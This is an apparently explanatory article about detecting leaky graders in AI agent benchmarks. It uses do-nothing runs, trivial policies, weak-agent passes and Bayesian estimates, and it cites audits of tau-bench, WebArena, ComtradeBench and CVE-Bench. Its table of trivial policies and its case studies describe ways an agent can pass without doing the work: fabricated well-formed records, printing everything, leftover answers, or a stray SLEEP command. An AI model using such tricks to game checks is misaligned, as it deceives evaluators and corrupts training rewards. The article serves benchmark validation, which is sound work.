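# Passes by weak agents and implausibly short runs as signs of a leaky agent grader

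## What is an agent grader, and what makes one leaky?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. It may run commands, edit files, click through a website or change records in a database. Developers and researchers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and usually report the share of tasks that an agent passes. A grader, rather than a person, usually decides whether each attempt passes. The grader may be a set of tests, a comparison with an expected result or a second model. Papers also call it a verifier, checker, scorer or evaluator.

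Older benchmarks were simpler to grade. A multiple-choice test, for example, needs only an answer key. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that agents instead produce free text, code and file edits, which take purpose-built methods to check. Mistakes in those methods can affect training as well as leaderboard scores. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, notes that the same verdicts serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so a lenient grader can train a model to repeat the errors the grader let through.

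A grader is leaky if the task and grader together let an agent pass without doing the intended work. An attempt that passes this way is a false pass.

### The parts of a task, and one attempt at it

Suppose a benchmark includes a task about a small web shop. The instruction is to cancel every unpaid order more than thirty days old and write the number of cancelled orders to a file, count.txt. The environment is a container, a sealed-off computer system, with the shop's database of 2,000 orders and some ordinary command-line tools. The task's author has also written a reference solution, a script that finds and cancels the 23 qualifying orders and writes the file. The grader is a short test script. The resource limits are ten minutes, one processor and two gigabytes of memory.

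Real tasks look much like this. Harbor is a framework for running agents in containers, and its *Overview* describes a task as a directory with an instruction, a configuration file, an environment, a solution and tests. In Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, which covers the same layout, the configuration file holds the time limit and the processor and memory allowances, and the reference solution is optional. Omitting the solution saves effort at first but is a mistake, because a reference solution that passes shows that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing one for every task for this reason.

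The reference solution has to work out its result, though. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, draws on experience as a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and objects to solutions that jump straight to an answer only the task's author could know. A script that wrote "23" into count.txt without opening the database would not show whether anyone else could find that number from the instruction.

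A run is one attempt by an agent at a task. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, runs it in the environment and records what it does. The run starts when the harness opens a fresh container and passes on the instruction. The agent lists the files, opens the database and queries it for old unpaid orders. When the query returns nothing, the agent prints a few rows, notices that the dates are in an unexpected format, corrects the query and gets 23 orders. It cancels them, runs the query again to check that none remain, writes count.txt and stops. The recorded steps make up the trajectory.

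The harness copies the test script into the container only at this point, and runs it. The script reads the database and the file, then writes a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

Bercovich warns that an agent can generally read anything the author builds into the container at the start, whereas files in the tests folder arrive after the agent has finished. Terminal-Bench 3.0 goes further and puts the grader in a separate container. The harness transfers the agent's output files there at the end of the run.

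Time limits also reflect how long a task's steps take. Bercovich once wrote a task that required installing Windows XP inside an emulator. The installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes, so the agent got two hours. No step in the shop task has to take long, but the agent still has to look at the database, change it and write a file.

### What each kind of grader reads

The test script in the shop example has access to a database and a file, but not to the failed query or the agent's recovery from it. Most graders are similarly limited, and the evidence they get varies a good deal between benchmarks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists this evidence for several benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the grader gets the final state of the filesystem. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported bugs in open-source software, it gets the repaired code and runs tests inside it. On τ²-bench,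 which simulates customer service, it gets the messages and the database before and after the conversation.

Unit tests run the agent's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. They check the code only on those inputs, so a wrong program can pass if the tests miss an edge case. To cover more cases, fuzz testing generates inputs automatically and compares the outputs of the agent's program with those of a trusted one. This helps only if a wrong program would give a wrong output on at least some of those inputs. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu(x), a function that returns x when x is positive and zero otherwise. If every test input is negative, the correct output is always zero, so a program that ignores its input and returns zero will pass.

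A final-state comparison checks records or files after the run against the state that a correct run should leave. Its advantage is that it ignores what the agent claims to have done. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent announces a booking, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. Someone must still decide how much of the state to compare. Abrich borrows two terms from program specification for this. The postcondition is that the requested change happened, and the frame condition is that nothing else changed. A grader for the shop task that checked only the 23 old orders would pass an agent that had cancelled all 2,000 orders.

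String matching checks only the text of the answer. Whole-string matching would require count.txt to contain exactly "23", while substring matching would accept any file containing "23", including one that lists every number from 1 to 2,000. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise benchmark authors to guard against agents that list all possible answers, to choose answers that are hard to guess, and to handle negation, since "not 23" also contains "23".

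A model judge is a language model that reads the agent's answer, or the whole trajectory, and decides whether it meets written criteria. It can observe more than the other graders and can assess work that has no single correct form. It can also give different verdicts on the same work, and Anthropic recommends calibrating it closely against human experts. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) adds that model judges tend to give undeserved credit. According to Bercovich, the rules for Terminal-Bench 3 allow them only in rare cases, and only if the task's author can show that the judge essentially never makes a mistake, for example because several different models always reach the same verdict.

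Anthropic and Bercovich both advise against graders that require particular steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the author did not foresee, and such a grader will fail them. This is good advice, but as Luo and colleagues observe, a grader that checks only outcomes cannot determine whether the agent reached them legitimately. Evidence of how the agent got there is in the trajectory, which the harness has saved but the grader usually has not checked.

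### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues set out two conditions for trusting a benchmark's verdicts. Task validity means that a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the target capability. Outcome validity means that the evaluation result truly indicates success at the task. Write C for "the agent has the capability", S for "the agent completes the task" and V for "the grader returns a pass". The two conditions are then

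C ⇔ S and S ⇔ V,

and a pass is good evidence of capability only if both links hold. Taken literally, the first condition is too strong, since a capable agent will sometimes slip. For false passes only one direction of each link matters: V should imply S, and S should imply C.

Zhu and colleagues organised the Agentic Benchmark Checklist around these conditions. They drew on their own experience of building benchmarks, known faults and a survey of 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers use or that have won academic awards. The ten items on task validity cover tools, the environment and the implementation, such as whether each run starts from a clean state, whether the agent is isolated from the correct answers, whether an automatic reference solver exists, and whether the benchmark's developers have inspected odd results in pilot runs. The items on outcome validity depend on the kind of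 grader. Another thirteen items concern reporting, including whether the developers publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. A benchmark gets one point for each applicable item it satisfies. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven and gaps in the reporting of all ten.

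The line between the two conditions is less clear than their definitions suggest, as the checklist's treatment of one fault shows. Some tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, contain a request that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does an agent that returns nothing, so the grader passes both. In their introduction and overview, Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, because an agent can succeed without knowing the ticketing rules. In their detailed assessment, they give the benchmark full marks for task validity and instead mark it down on outcome validity, because the expected answers and end states are too easy to reach by accident. Their companion website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, also gives it 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome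 validity.

Both readings are defensible because they depend on different definitions of completing the task. If it means leaving the database in the right state, the silent agent completes the task without the capability, and the link between C and S breaks. If it means looking up the ticket and giving the customer a correct refusal, the silent agent has not completed the task, and the link between S and V breaks. The instruction, the environment and the grader together determine which of these the benchmark measures, so it makes sense to call the combination leaky and not spend long on which part is at fault.

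A false pass does not require an agent that meant to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its 2025 guidance on cheating in evaluations that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. Luo and colleagues classify what they call an "unearned pass" as a violation only when the trajectory gives evidence of a mechanism, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. The remaining unearned passes include honest work that was wrong or incomplete but still passed. This distinction is useful for judging models but matters much less for judging a grader, since a program that does nothing has no intentions and can still pass.

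### Three sources of false passes

A trivial specification sets a goal that takes no work to reach. Suppose the shop task's database contains only recent orders and the task no longer requires the agent to write count.txt. No order qualifies for cancellation, so the correct final database is identical to the initial one, and an agent that never opens it passes. The grader compares the two states accurately, but the specification is at fault.

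An exposed answer lets the agent copy a result it should have worked out. The task author might run the reference solution while building the container and forget to delete the resulting count.txt. If the grader checks only that file, an agent can pass by leaving it in place or copying the number from it. NIST also mentions models that looked up benchmark answers online, outside the container, and agents that found information about later versions of a codebase in the history stored with it.

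Finally, a grader may accept wrong outcomes. For example, a test might require 23 cancelled orders but not check which ones. An agent that cancels the first 23 orders in the table will pass, even though it cancelled paid orders and left the overdue ones alone.

The reference solution would pass in all three versions of the shop task, so running it does not reveal the leak. Even a grader that passed every run would accept it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a reliable grader must reject wrong work as well as accept correct work, and that neither property can be established from its source code or from leaderboard scores. They test a grader on attempts whose correctness they know in advance. The reference solution and a harmless variation must pass, while doing nothing and a version with one step missing must fail. Success on these tests shows only that the grader can separate the attempts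 they built, and real agents may produce others.

The opposite error is a false failure, in which the grader rejects acceptable work and the agent loses credit. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) notes that false passes, by contrast, can limit the accuracy of a system that uses resampling, which means trying repeatedly and relying on the grader to pick out a correct attempt.

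Building test attempts for every task takes effort, but three warning signs can reveal some false passes with less work. The first is a pass by a do-nothing run, which is a control run that submits nothing and leaves the environment unchanged, or by a trivial policy, which follows a fixed rule such as printing every record in the database. The second is a pass by a small model on a task that is supposed to be hard. The third is a pass in a run too short to contain the work, such as one on the original shop task where the agent wrote one file and never opened the database.

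## Why does a pass by a weak agent count as evidence against the grader?

A weak agent is one whose score on the rest of the benchmark predicts that it should fail the task in question. If it passes anyway, either the task is leaky, or the task is sound and the agent managed the work. Which is likelier depends on how often each would produce such a pass, and on how common leaky tasks are to begin with. Bayes' rule combines these quantities:

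P(leaky | weak pass) = P(pass | leaky) P(leaky) / [P(pass | leaky) P(leaky) + P(pass | sound) P(sound)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(leaky) is the prior, the share of tasks expected to be leaky before seeing any runs, and P(sound) is the remaining share. P(pass | leaky) is the chance that this agent passes a leaky task by any means. P(pass | sound) is the chance that it passes a sound task as hard as this one appears to be. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability that the task is leaky after seeing the agent pass.

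### A worked example

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 supposedly hard tasks, 100 are leaky. A small model passes 60% of the leaky tasks and 5% of the sound ones, so 60 of its 105 passes are on leaky tasks. A pass by this model therefore raises the probability that a task is leaky from 10% to 57%.

Now suppose the sound tasks are much easier than their labels suggest, and the model passes half of them. There are still 60 passes on leaky tasks, but now there are 450 on sound ones, so a pass raises the probability of a leak only to 12%. The observation and the grader are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how hard we expect the sound tasks to be.

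The likelihood ratio, P(pass | leaky) / P(pass | sound), measures how strongly a pass counts as evidence of a leak. It is 12 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, so odds of 1 to 9 become 12 to 9, which is 57% again. Weak agents are the useful ones here because a strong agent passes most tasks whether or not they leak. A strong agent that passes 95% of leaky tasks and 90% of sound ones has a ratio of about 1.06, so its pass raises the probability of a leak only from 10% to 10.5%. A failure by the weak agent is mildly reassuring because it lowers the probability from 10% to about 4.5%.

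A prior of 10% is not far from what researchers have found. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which agents passed without a correct patch on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% of those in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the same source. With those priors and the other numbers from the first case, a weak pass raises the probability of a leak to 40% and 50%, respectively. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about 5% for invalid questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That figure is less useful as a prior for leaks, because it includes wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions, which can just as easily make a model lose credit.

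The 60% is harder to justify, since a leak helps only an agent that uses it. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audited the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, including tasks that reviewers had rejected. The average pass rate was 41% on tasks rejected for a hackable grader and 64% on tasks rejected as too easy. If those were the only two explanations for a pass, a pass would slightly favour an easy task over a hackable grader. But these averages cover whichever agents the benchmark happened to run, and a language model assigned the reasons for rejection, so they give only a rough idea of how often a weak agent would pass.

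### When no sound task allows a pass

Some passes can be interpreted without estimating the task's difficulty. If a task requires a change to the environment, a do-nothing run cannot pass a sound version of it. P(pass | sound) is then zero, so the second term in the denominator disappears, and a single pass raises the posterior probability that the task is unsound to 100% for any prior above zero.

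The premise needs checking for each task. It fails for the τ-bench tasks that call for a refusal, which, according to Zhu and colleagues, make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

The other exception is a recording error. Suppose the harness wrongly records one failure in 1,000 as a pass, and a do-nothing run passes one leaky task in ten. With the 10% prior, a do-nothing pass then puts the probability of a leak at 92% instead of 100%. A second do-nothing pass raises it above 99.9%, provided that recording errors occur at random. But some faults persist across runs. If the harness reuses a shop container in which an earlier agent cancelled the right orders and wrote count.txt, every later do-nothing run will pass too. Zhu and colleagues found a similar fault in BIRD, a database-query benchmark that does not reset its database file between runs. The repeat should therefore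 start from a freshly built environment.

Infrastructure can also make pass rates misleadingly low. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found that all 18 ordinary attempts at one Terminal-Bench 3 task had ended in infrastructure failures before any substantive work, so the recorded pass rate of 0% did not measure the task's difficulty.

A failed do-nothing run is much weaker evidence than a passed one. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues point out that it rules out only the simplest leak. In the example above, a do-nothing agent would also fail nine in ten leaky tasks, so a failure lowers the probability of a leak from 10% to about 9%.

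### What repeated runs add

Repeated passes on the same task may add little or no evidence of a leak, because the small model's 5% pass rate on sound tasks is an average over tasks. Suppose the model passes one task five times out of five. If it always passes one sound task in twenty and never passes the others, and leaky tasks divide in the same all-or-nothing way, then five passes are exactly as likely as one. The likelihood ratio stays at 12 and the probability of a leak stays at 57%. Raising the ratio to the fifth power, which gives about 250,000 and near-certainty of a leak, would be right only if the model had the same 5% chance of passing every sound task on every run.

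Real agents are somewhere between these extremes, and often close to the second. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs by a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. It passed 19.5% of all runs. If every task had that pass rate, the expected number of tasks with eight passes would be about 0.0003. Stronger agents show a similar pattern. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes an agent built on GPT-5 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, this agent always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and varies on the rest.

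METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tries out a model in which repeated attempts at one task share a success rate, which varies around the predicted value p with variance 0.1 × p(1 − p). Under this model, an agent with a predicted success rate of 5% has about a 1 in 6,300 chance of passing a sound task five times in a row. Treating the runs as independent gives 1 in 3.2 million, which is about 500 times too small if the shared-rate model is right.

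Repeated runs do help estimate the agent's pass rate on the task. If the true rate were 55%, five straight passes would happen only 5% of the time, so the rate is probably higher. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variance in agents' results into differences between tasks and inconsistency within a task, and more trials per task reduce only the variance from inconsistency. An easy task and a leaky one can both have a pass rate near 100%, so measuring that rate more precisely doesn't show which kind of task it is.

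The pass rate is still useful because it can expose a fluke. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times for this reason and treats a pass in only one of the five runs as luck. That is a little too dismissive for finding leaks, since a grader that accepts a lucky wrong answer one time in five has a fault worth fixing.

### Several small models agreeing

Using different models instead of repeated runs doesn't solve the problem, because the models face the same task, and if it is easy, all of them will tend to pass. If their passes were independent, three small models with the pass rates from the first case would give a ratio of 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 and a 99.5% probability of a leak. But the second and third passes add no evidence if all three models can do the same sound tasks and pass the same leaky ones.

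Software engineers faced this problem when they hoped that separately written versions of a program would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled how programmers tend to introduce faults that make their versions fail at the same time. Some inputs are harder to handle, and separate teams get them wrong even if they never communicate.

Language models behave similarly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi estimation, rough numerical guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied independently around its average for that question. But the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike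 than models from different families, so picking small models from different developers may not help much.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such correlations into an effective number of votes. Nine models classified the relationship between pairs of sentences on 1,000 items. With k models and an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

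The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with that correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. All nine were right on 290 items, compared with about 30 expected if models with their average accuracy were independent. These models were judges answering short questions, and agents working through long tasks may be less alike. Kohli also found that shared difficulty, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. The models also shared habits, such as seeing contradictions where there were none. Small agents could likewise share a habit that happens to satisfy a lax grader. Their agreement would then be a sign of a leak, but the number of passes can't distinguish this from an easy task. Whether stronger agents fail the same task is more informative,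 because easiness doesn't explain why weak agents would pass a task that stronger ones fail.

### Lucky guesses

A weak agent can pass some tasks by luck, even if the grader has no hidden fault. If a task ends in a choice among four options, a random guess passes 25% of the time. With independent guesses, the chance of passing all k runs is 0.25^k, which is 6% for two runs and 0.1% for five. The chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.75^k, or 76% for five runs. One pass in five runs is therefore very little evidence against the grader, but five passes nearly rule out random guessing.

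*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates the chance of reaching a given number of correct answers in ten attempts at a five-option question. By the binomial formula, a random guesser gets six or more right about 0.6% of the time. All of these figures assume a fresh guess on each run. A model that always picks the second option will pass every run on a quarter of four-option tasks, unless the harness shuffles the options.

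Strictly speaking, a four-option task is always a little leaky, because an agent can pass it by guessing. Benchmark authors usually accept a known guessing rate, but guessing also makes any further leak harder to detect. If the small model in the first case guesses among four options whenever it would otherwise fail, its pass rate rises from 60% to 70% with a leak and from 5% to 29% without one. The probability that a pass indicates a leak then falls from 57% to 21%.

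Many agent tasks have far more possible answers. Someone guessing the shop's number of cancelled orders at random, between 0 and 2,000, would be right about once in 2,000 attempts, though ruling out absurd values would improve the odds. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a scoring guide for this problem, which rates a task as a moderate concern once uninformed guessing would pass it about 10% of the time. The highest rating also requires clear evidence in the transcript that the model guessed the answer.

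### Where the expected pass rate comes from

Everything except the impossible cases depends on P(pass | sound), and nobody observes it directly. One estimate uses the time a human expert needs. METR fits the formula

P(pass) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where t is the human time for the task, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented agent with h = 10 minutes and β = 1, and a task estimated at two hours. Its expected pass rate is about 8%, and with the 10% prior and a 60% pass rate on leaky tasks, a pass gives a 46% probability of a leak. Human times are noisy, however. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. If the two-hour task really takes 30 minutes, the probability of a leak is 21%, and if it takes eight hours, 77%.

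The reference solution can provide another estimate before any agent runs the task. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted passes on unseen coding tasks from the problem statement, the reference solution, the tests and the state of the codebase. Their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for a baseline that used only each agent's average pass rate. This is good enough to rank tasks roughly, but AUC measures only the ranking, so a task with a predicted pass probability of 5% could have a true probability of 15%.

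Other agents' results usually give the most precise estimate of how often a weak agent would pass a task with a sound grader. A Rasch model gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and sets the chance of a pass at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, fits this model to 250 tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the expected pass rates for its three tiers of agents, from strongest to weakest, are 77%, 61% and 42%. If the weakest agents passed leaky tasks 60% of the time, a pass by one of them on the median task would hardly be suspicious, because the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.4.

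Estimating difficulty this way is circular. If a leak lets every agent pass, the fitted difficulty falls until a pass by even the weakest agent looks normal, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues raise a related concern about statistical audits that infer a task's properties from the same responses that produce the score. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, partly avoid the problem in the first stage of their method, where they compare a model's result on each question with its accuracy on the others, so that a faulty question doesn't inflate the measure of ability used to check it. The question's difficulty must still be estimated, and if the estimate relies on the suspicious passes, a leaky task can look easy. A human time estimate made before any agent attempted the task does not have this problem.

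## Which tasks can be passed by doing nothing or almost nothing?

If a task requires the agent to change something, a pass by an agent that does nothing is close to conclusive evidence of a leak. Do-nothing agents have passed tasks in several widely used benchmarks, usually because the correct final state was the same as the starting state or because the grader accepted an empty answer.

### τ-bench

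τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline and a retailer. The agent receives a policy document, talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to read and change a database. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It does this by hashing, as Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, point out. Hashing reduces the whole database to a short fingerprint, which changes if any record does. For some tasks the grader also checks whether the agent's messages contain a required piece of text.

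This is why an agent that does nothing can pass a task where the correct response is to refuse. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a customer wants a refund for a flight, and the agent should look up the booking and see that the ticket is non-refundable. The task has no required text, so an agent that ends the conversation immediately also passes.

An agent that did nothing on every task passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model in 2024, passed 35% of the airline tasks. The do-nothing agent compares even better on pass^k, a reliability measure that counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts. A real agent's pass^k falls as k grows because it sometimes fails tasks it passed on other attempts. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so its airline score stays at 38% for any k.

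The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because passing all of them would have given it a score of at least 38%. It most likely failed them by making changes that the policy forbids. So these tasks measure whether an agent refrains from a forbidden change, but not whether it had a reason to refrain.

For the same reason, the do-nothing agent's total score of 38% doesn't measure how much τ-bench inflated the GPT-4o agent's score, although Zhu and colleagues write that the benchmark overestimates performance by 38%. The GPT-4o agent scored 35%. How much of that was unearned depends on how many of its refusals came after it looked at the booking, which only the trajectories can show.

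A second trivial agent printed all the data into the conversation. It changed no records, so it passed everything the do-nothing agent passed. It also passed the tasks whose required text appears word for word in the database, another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, which brought its totals to 40% for airline and 9.6% for retail.

In the later test by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, an empty trajectory passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. The earlier figure of 6% would be about seven tasks. The difference of roughly two could come from a correction to the task files between the tests or from a slightly different counting rule, but these are guesses. Both groups say an empty trajectory passes when a task needs no database change and no particular output.

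The grader handled the rest of their test correctly. When they replayed a conversation that had passed, it passed again, and it failed when they altered one of its database changes or replaced the required answer with a wrong one. So the grader compares outcomes accurately, and the problem is limited to tasks where the right outcome is no change. In their summary, they therefore mark τ-bench as passing the check for credit to empty submissions. A reader who saw only the summary could easily miss the five tasks, which is a good reason to publish do-nothing results task by task.

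### Empty and unchanged submissions

WebArena tests agents on copies of real websites. Some of its tasks ask for something that the site does not offer, and the correct reply is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the model judge also accepts an empty reply, so an agent that does nothing passes about 4.4% of the benchmark. This is harder to excuse than the τ-bench case, where an untouched database is the correct result of a refusal. An empty reply is different from "N/A", and a check for an empty string would have caught it.

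In one run of WildClawBench, a benchmark of long real-world tasks, an agent was supposed to summarise a book chapter but stopped after reading the file, without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the submission as invalid, but the scoring code still gave it full marks. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this malfunction in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, an audit of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks for scores that the work did not justify. When they rescored the run and required a valid submission, the score fell from 1 to 0. The agent had not tried to exploit anything, and a control run with an empty file would probably have revealed the fault before anyone tested a model. The auditors had selected this benchmark's runs because they looked suspicious, so the case doesn't show how common such malfunctions are.

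Graders that award partial credit can reward an empty answer without fully passing it. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent fetches trade records from an unreliable data service, removes duplicates and submits a clean set. An empty data file scored 0.648 out of 1 if it came with tidy metadata and a tidy log. The correctness points depended on whether the number of submitted records matched the number the agent declared, so submitting zero records and declaring zero satisfied that check. The robustness points depended on whether the log mentioned retries. Whether 0.648 counts as a false pass depends on the pass threshold that the benchmark's users set, but it would be a high training reward for submitting no data.

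Scores relative to a baseline raise a similar problem, because the agent may already have the baseline in its working folder. *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 problems in computer architecture, such as writing the rule a processor's cache uses to discard data. The score is the submitted design's performance divided by that of a baseline design. In some settings the agent receives starter files to edit, and if one of them already implements the baseline, the agent can submit it unchanged and score 1.0.

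Submitting a copy of the starter file would not beat the baseline, but it could still beat other agents. Three of the four agents in the study averaged less than 1.0 when they had no simulator to try their designs on. The official simulator measures how well a design runs and does not check who wrote it. Wang and colleagues look for copied starter files later, when they review the trajectories. An automatic comparison of the submission with the starter file would catch exact copies earlier, but it would miss a copy with one trivial edit.

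### Do-nothing and reference runs as routine controls

Terminal-Bench uses the do-nothing run as a standard control and pairs it with a run of the reference solution. Both are easy to set up in Harbor's task format, which keeps the solution and the tests separate. The reference control runs the solution and then the tests, while the do-nothing control runs only the tests. Neither needs a language model, so each takes little more time than building the container.

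The two controls are much more useful together than apart, because a grader that passes everything will pass the reference solution, and one that fails everything will fail the do-nothing run. A maintainer wants the reference solution to pass and the do-nothing run to fail on the same task. If both pass, the grader accepts the starting state, so either the task is leaky or inaction is correct. If both fail, something is wrong with the reference solution, the environment or the grader. The reference solution can also fail while the do-nothing run passes, for example if the grader only reruns old tests that already passed and the reference solution breaks one of them.

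Control runs have become routine, as the production record of Terminal-Bench 3 shows. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues audited 28,801 runs, of which 1,605 were reference runs and 1,309 were do-nothing runs, so controls made up about a tenth of the total. There were enough do-nothing runs for about two on each of the 639 scored tasks. The audit does not report how many of them passed, a number that would directly estimate how often newly written tasks accept the starting state.

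On 125 of the tasks, no ordinary agent had passed honestly, and on 14 of these the reference solution failed too. The auditors kept 78 as credible unsolved problems, but 53 of those had only one recorded reference run, so the auditors could have missed a grader that gives inconsistent verdicts. They recommend that benchmarks publish results showing that, for every hard task, the reference solution passes and an empty one fails.

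Few benchmarks have published the score of a trivial agent. Of the ten that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, had done so, and its trivial agent was a search engine. Zhu and colleagues also wrote a sample report for the database benchmark BIRD as a model of good reporting. In it, a do-nothing agent scores 0%, which they take to confirm that the evaluation is rigorous. That conclusion is too strong, because according to the same report 11.65% of the reference queries are incorrect, and a do-nothing run cannot detect any of those errors.

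### Stronger trivial policies

A grader that fails agents for doing nothing may still pass agents that do almost nothing. The table lists some trivial policies for the task of cancelling the 23 overdue orders and writing the count to count.txt, ordered roughly by how much they resemble real work.

| Policy | Example on the shop task | What a pass exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Leave the container as it was | The grader accepts the starting state |
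| Submit an empty answer | Create count.txt with nothing in it | The grader checks only that the file exists |
| Give a constant or random answer | Write "0" | The answer is guessable, or never varies |
| Print everything | Write every number from 1 to 2,000 | The grader looks for the answer anywhere in the text |
| Invent well-formed content | Write a plausible count and a log of cancellations that never happened | The grader checks the form, or relies on the agent's own report |
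| Leave a hollow workspace | Delete every order but keep the empty table | The grader checks the structure, or only that no overdue orders remain |
| Stop the reference solution early | Write the correct count but cancel nothing | The grader ignores part of the task |
| Change one number in the reference solution | Cancel orders over 40 days old instead of 30 | The grader or the data cannot separate nearly right from right |

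The policies near the top need almost no knowledge of the task, so a developer can write them once and run them on a whole benchmark, while those at the bottom need a separate version for each task. Even running all of them covers only fixed attempts, and none of them searches for hidden answers or tampers with the tests.

A constant answer can pass because of a poorly chosen task as well as poor test inputs, like the all-negative ones for relu(x). KernelBench tasks require fast programs that run on graphics processors, and the grader tests them on random numbers. Zhu and colleagues point out that one task applies softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1, and then takes the mean. The mean of n such numbers is always 1/n, so a program that returns this constant is correct for any ordinary input. The grader is sound here, but the task doesn't require the computation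 it was supposed to measure.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues submitted 2,345 made-up records to ComtradeBench. The records were in the correct format but none matched a real one, and they scored 0.987, the same as the correct records. When the team submitted correct records with a report that contradicted them, the score fell by 0.398.

A fixed script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100 on the same benchmark, compared with 97.5 for the two leading models. Both the grader and the harness were at fault. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, leaving the model with hardly any decisions to make. The developers tested both faults on one task with seven models. Under the original harness, all seven tied, even when the grader compared their records with the true ones. Once the models had to do the work themselves and the grader checked the records,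 their average scores ranged from 0 to 1. If a trivial policy matches the best models, it is worth checking whether the harness is doing the task before anyone rewrites the grader.

Some graders check for a sign of success that an agent can easily produce without succeeding. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. One of its checks searched the database log for SLEEP, a command that pauses a database and that attackers use to extract information from the delay. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran it. According to Zhu and colleagues, this inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

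Some other graders pass these tests. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard checks whether a model writes correct calls to software functions. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tried five prepared answers on each of 400 questions: the correct call, and versions with an altered value, invented content, a wrong name or empty arguments. The grader passed all 400 correct calls and rejected the other 1,600 answers. The test needed no model and finished within seconds, so time and computing power are weak reasons to skip it.

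Passes at the bottom of the ladder need more care to interpret. *Veritas* requires a grader to reject a version of the reference solution with one step missing, which is reasonable if the step affects the result, but a pass is correct if the step only checks the work. A solution with one number changed may also deserve to pass. Suppose the shop has no unpaid orders between 30 and 40 days old. A solution that uses 40 days instead of 30 then cancels the right orders, and a grader that checks the outcome should pass it. Adding an unpaid order that is 35 days old would make that solution fail without any change to the grader. In other tasks a small numerical error is acceptable, so before running the control, the developer has to decide how large an error should fail.

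### When doing nothing is correct

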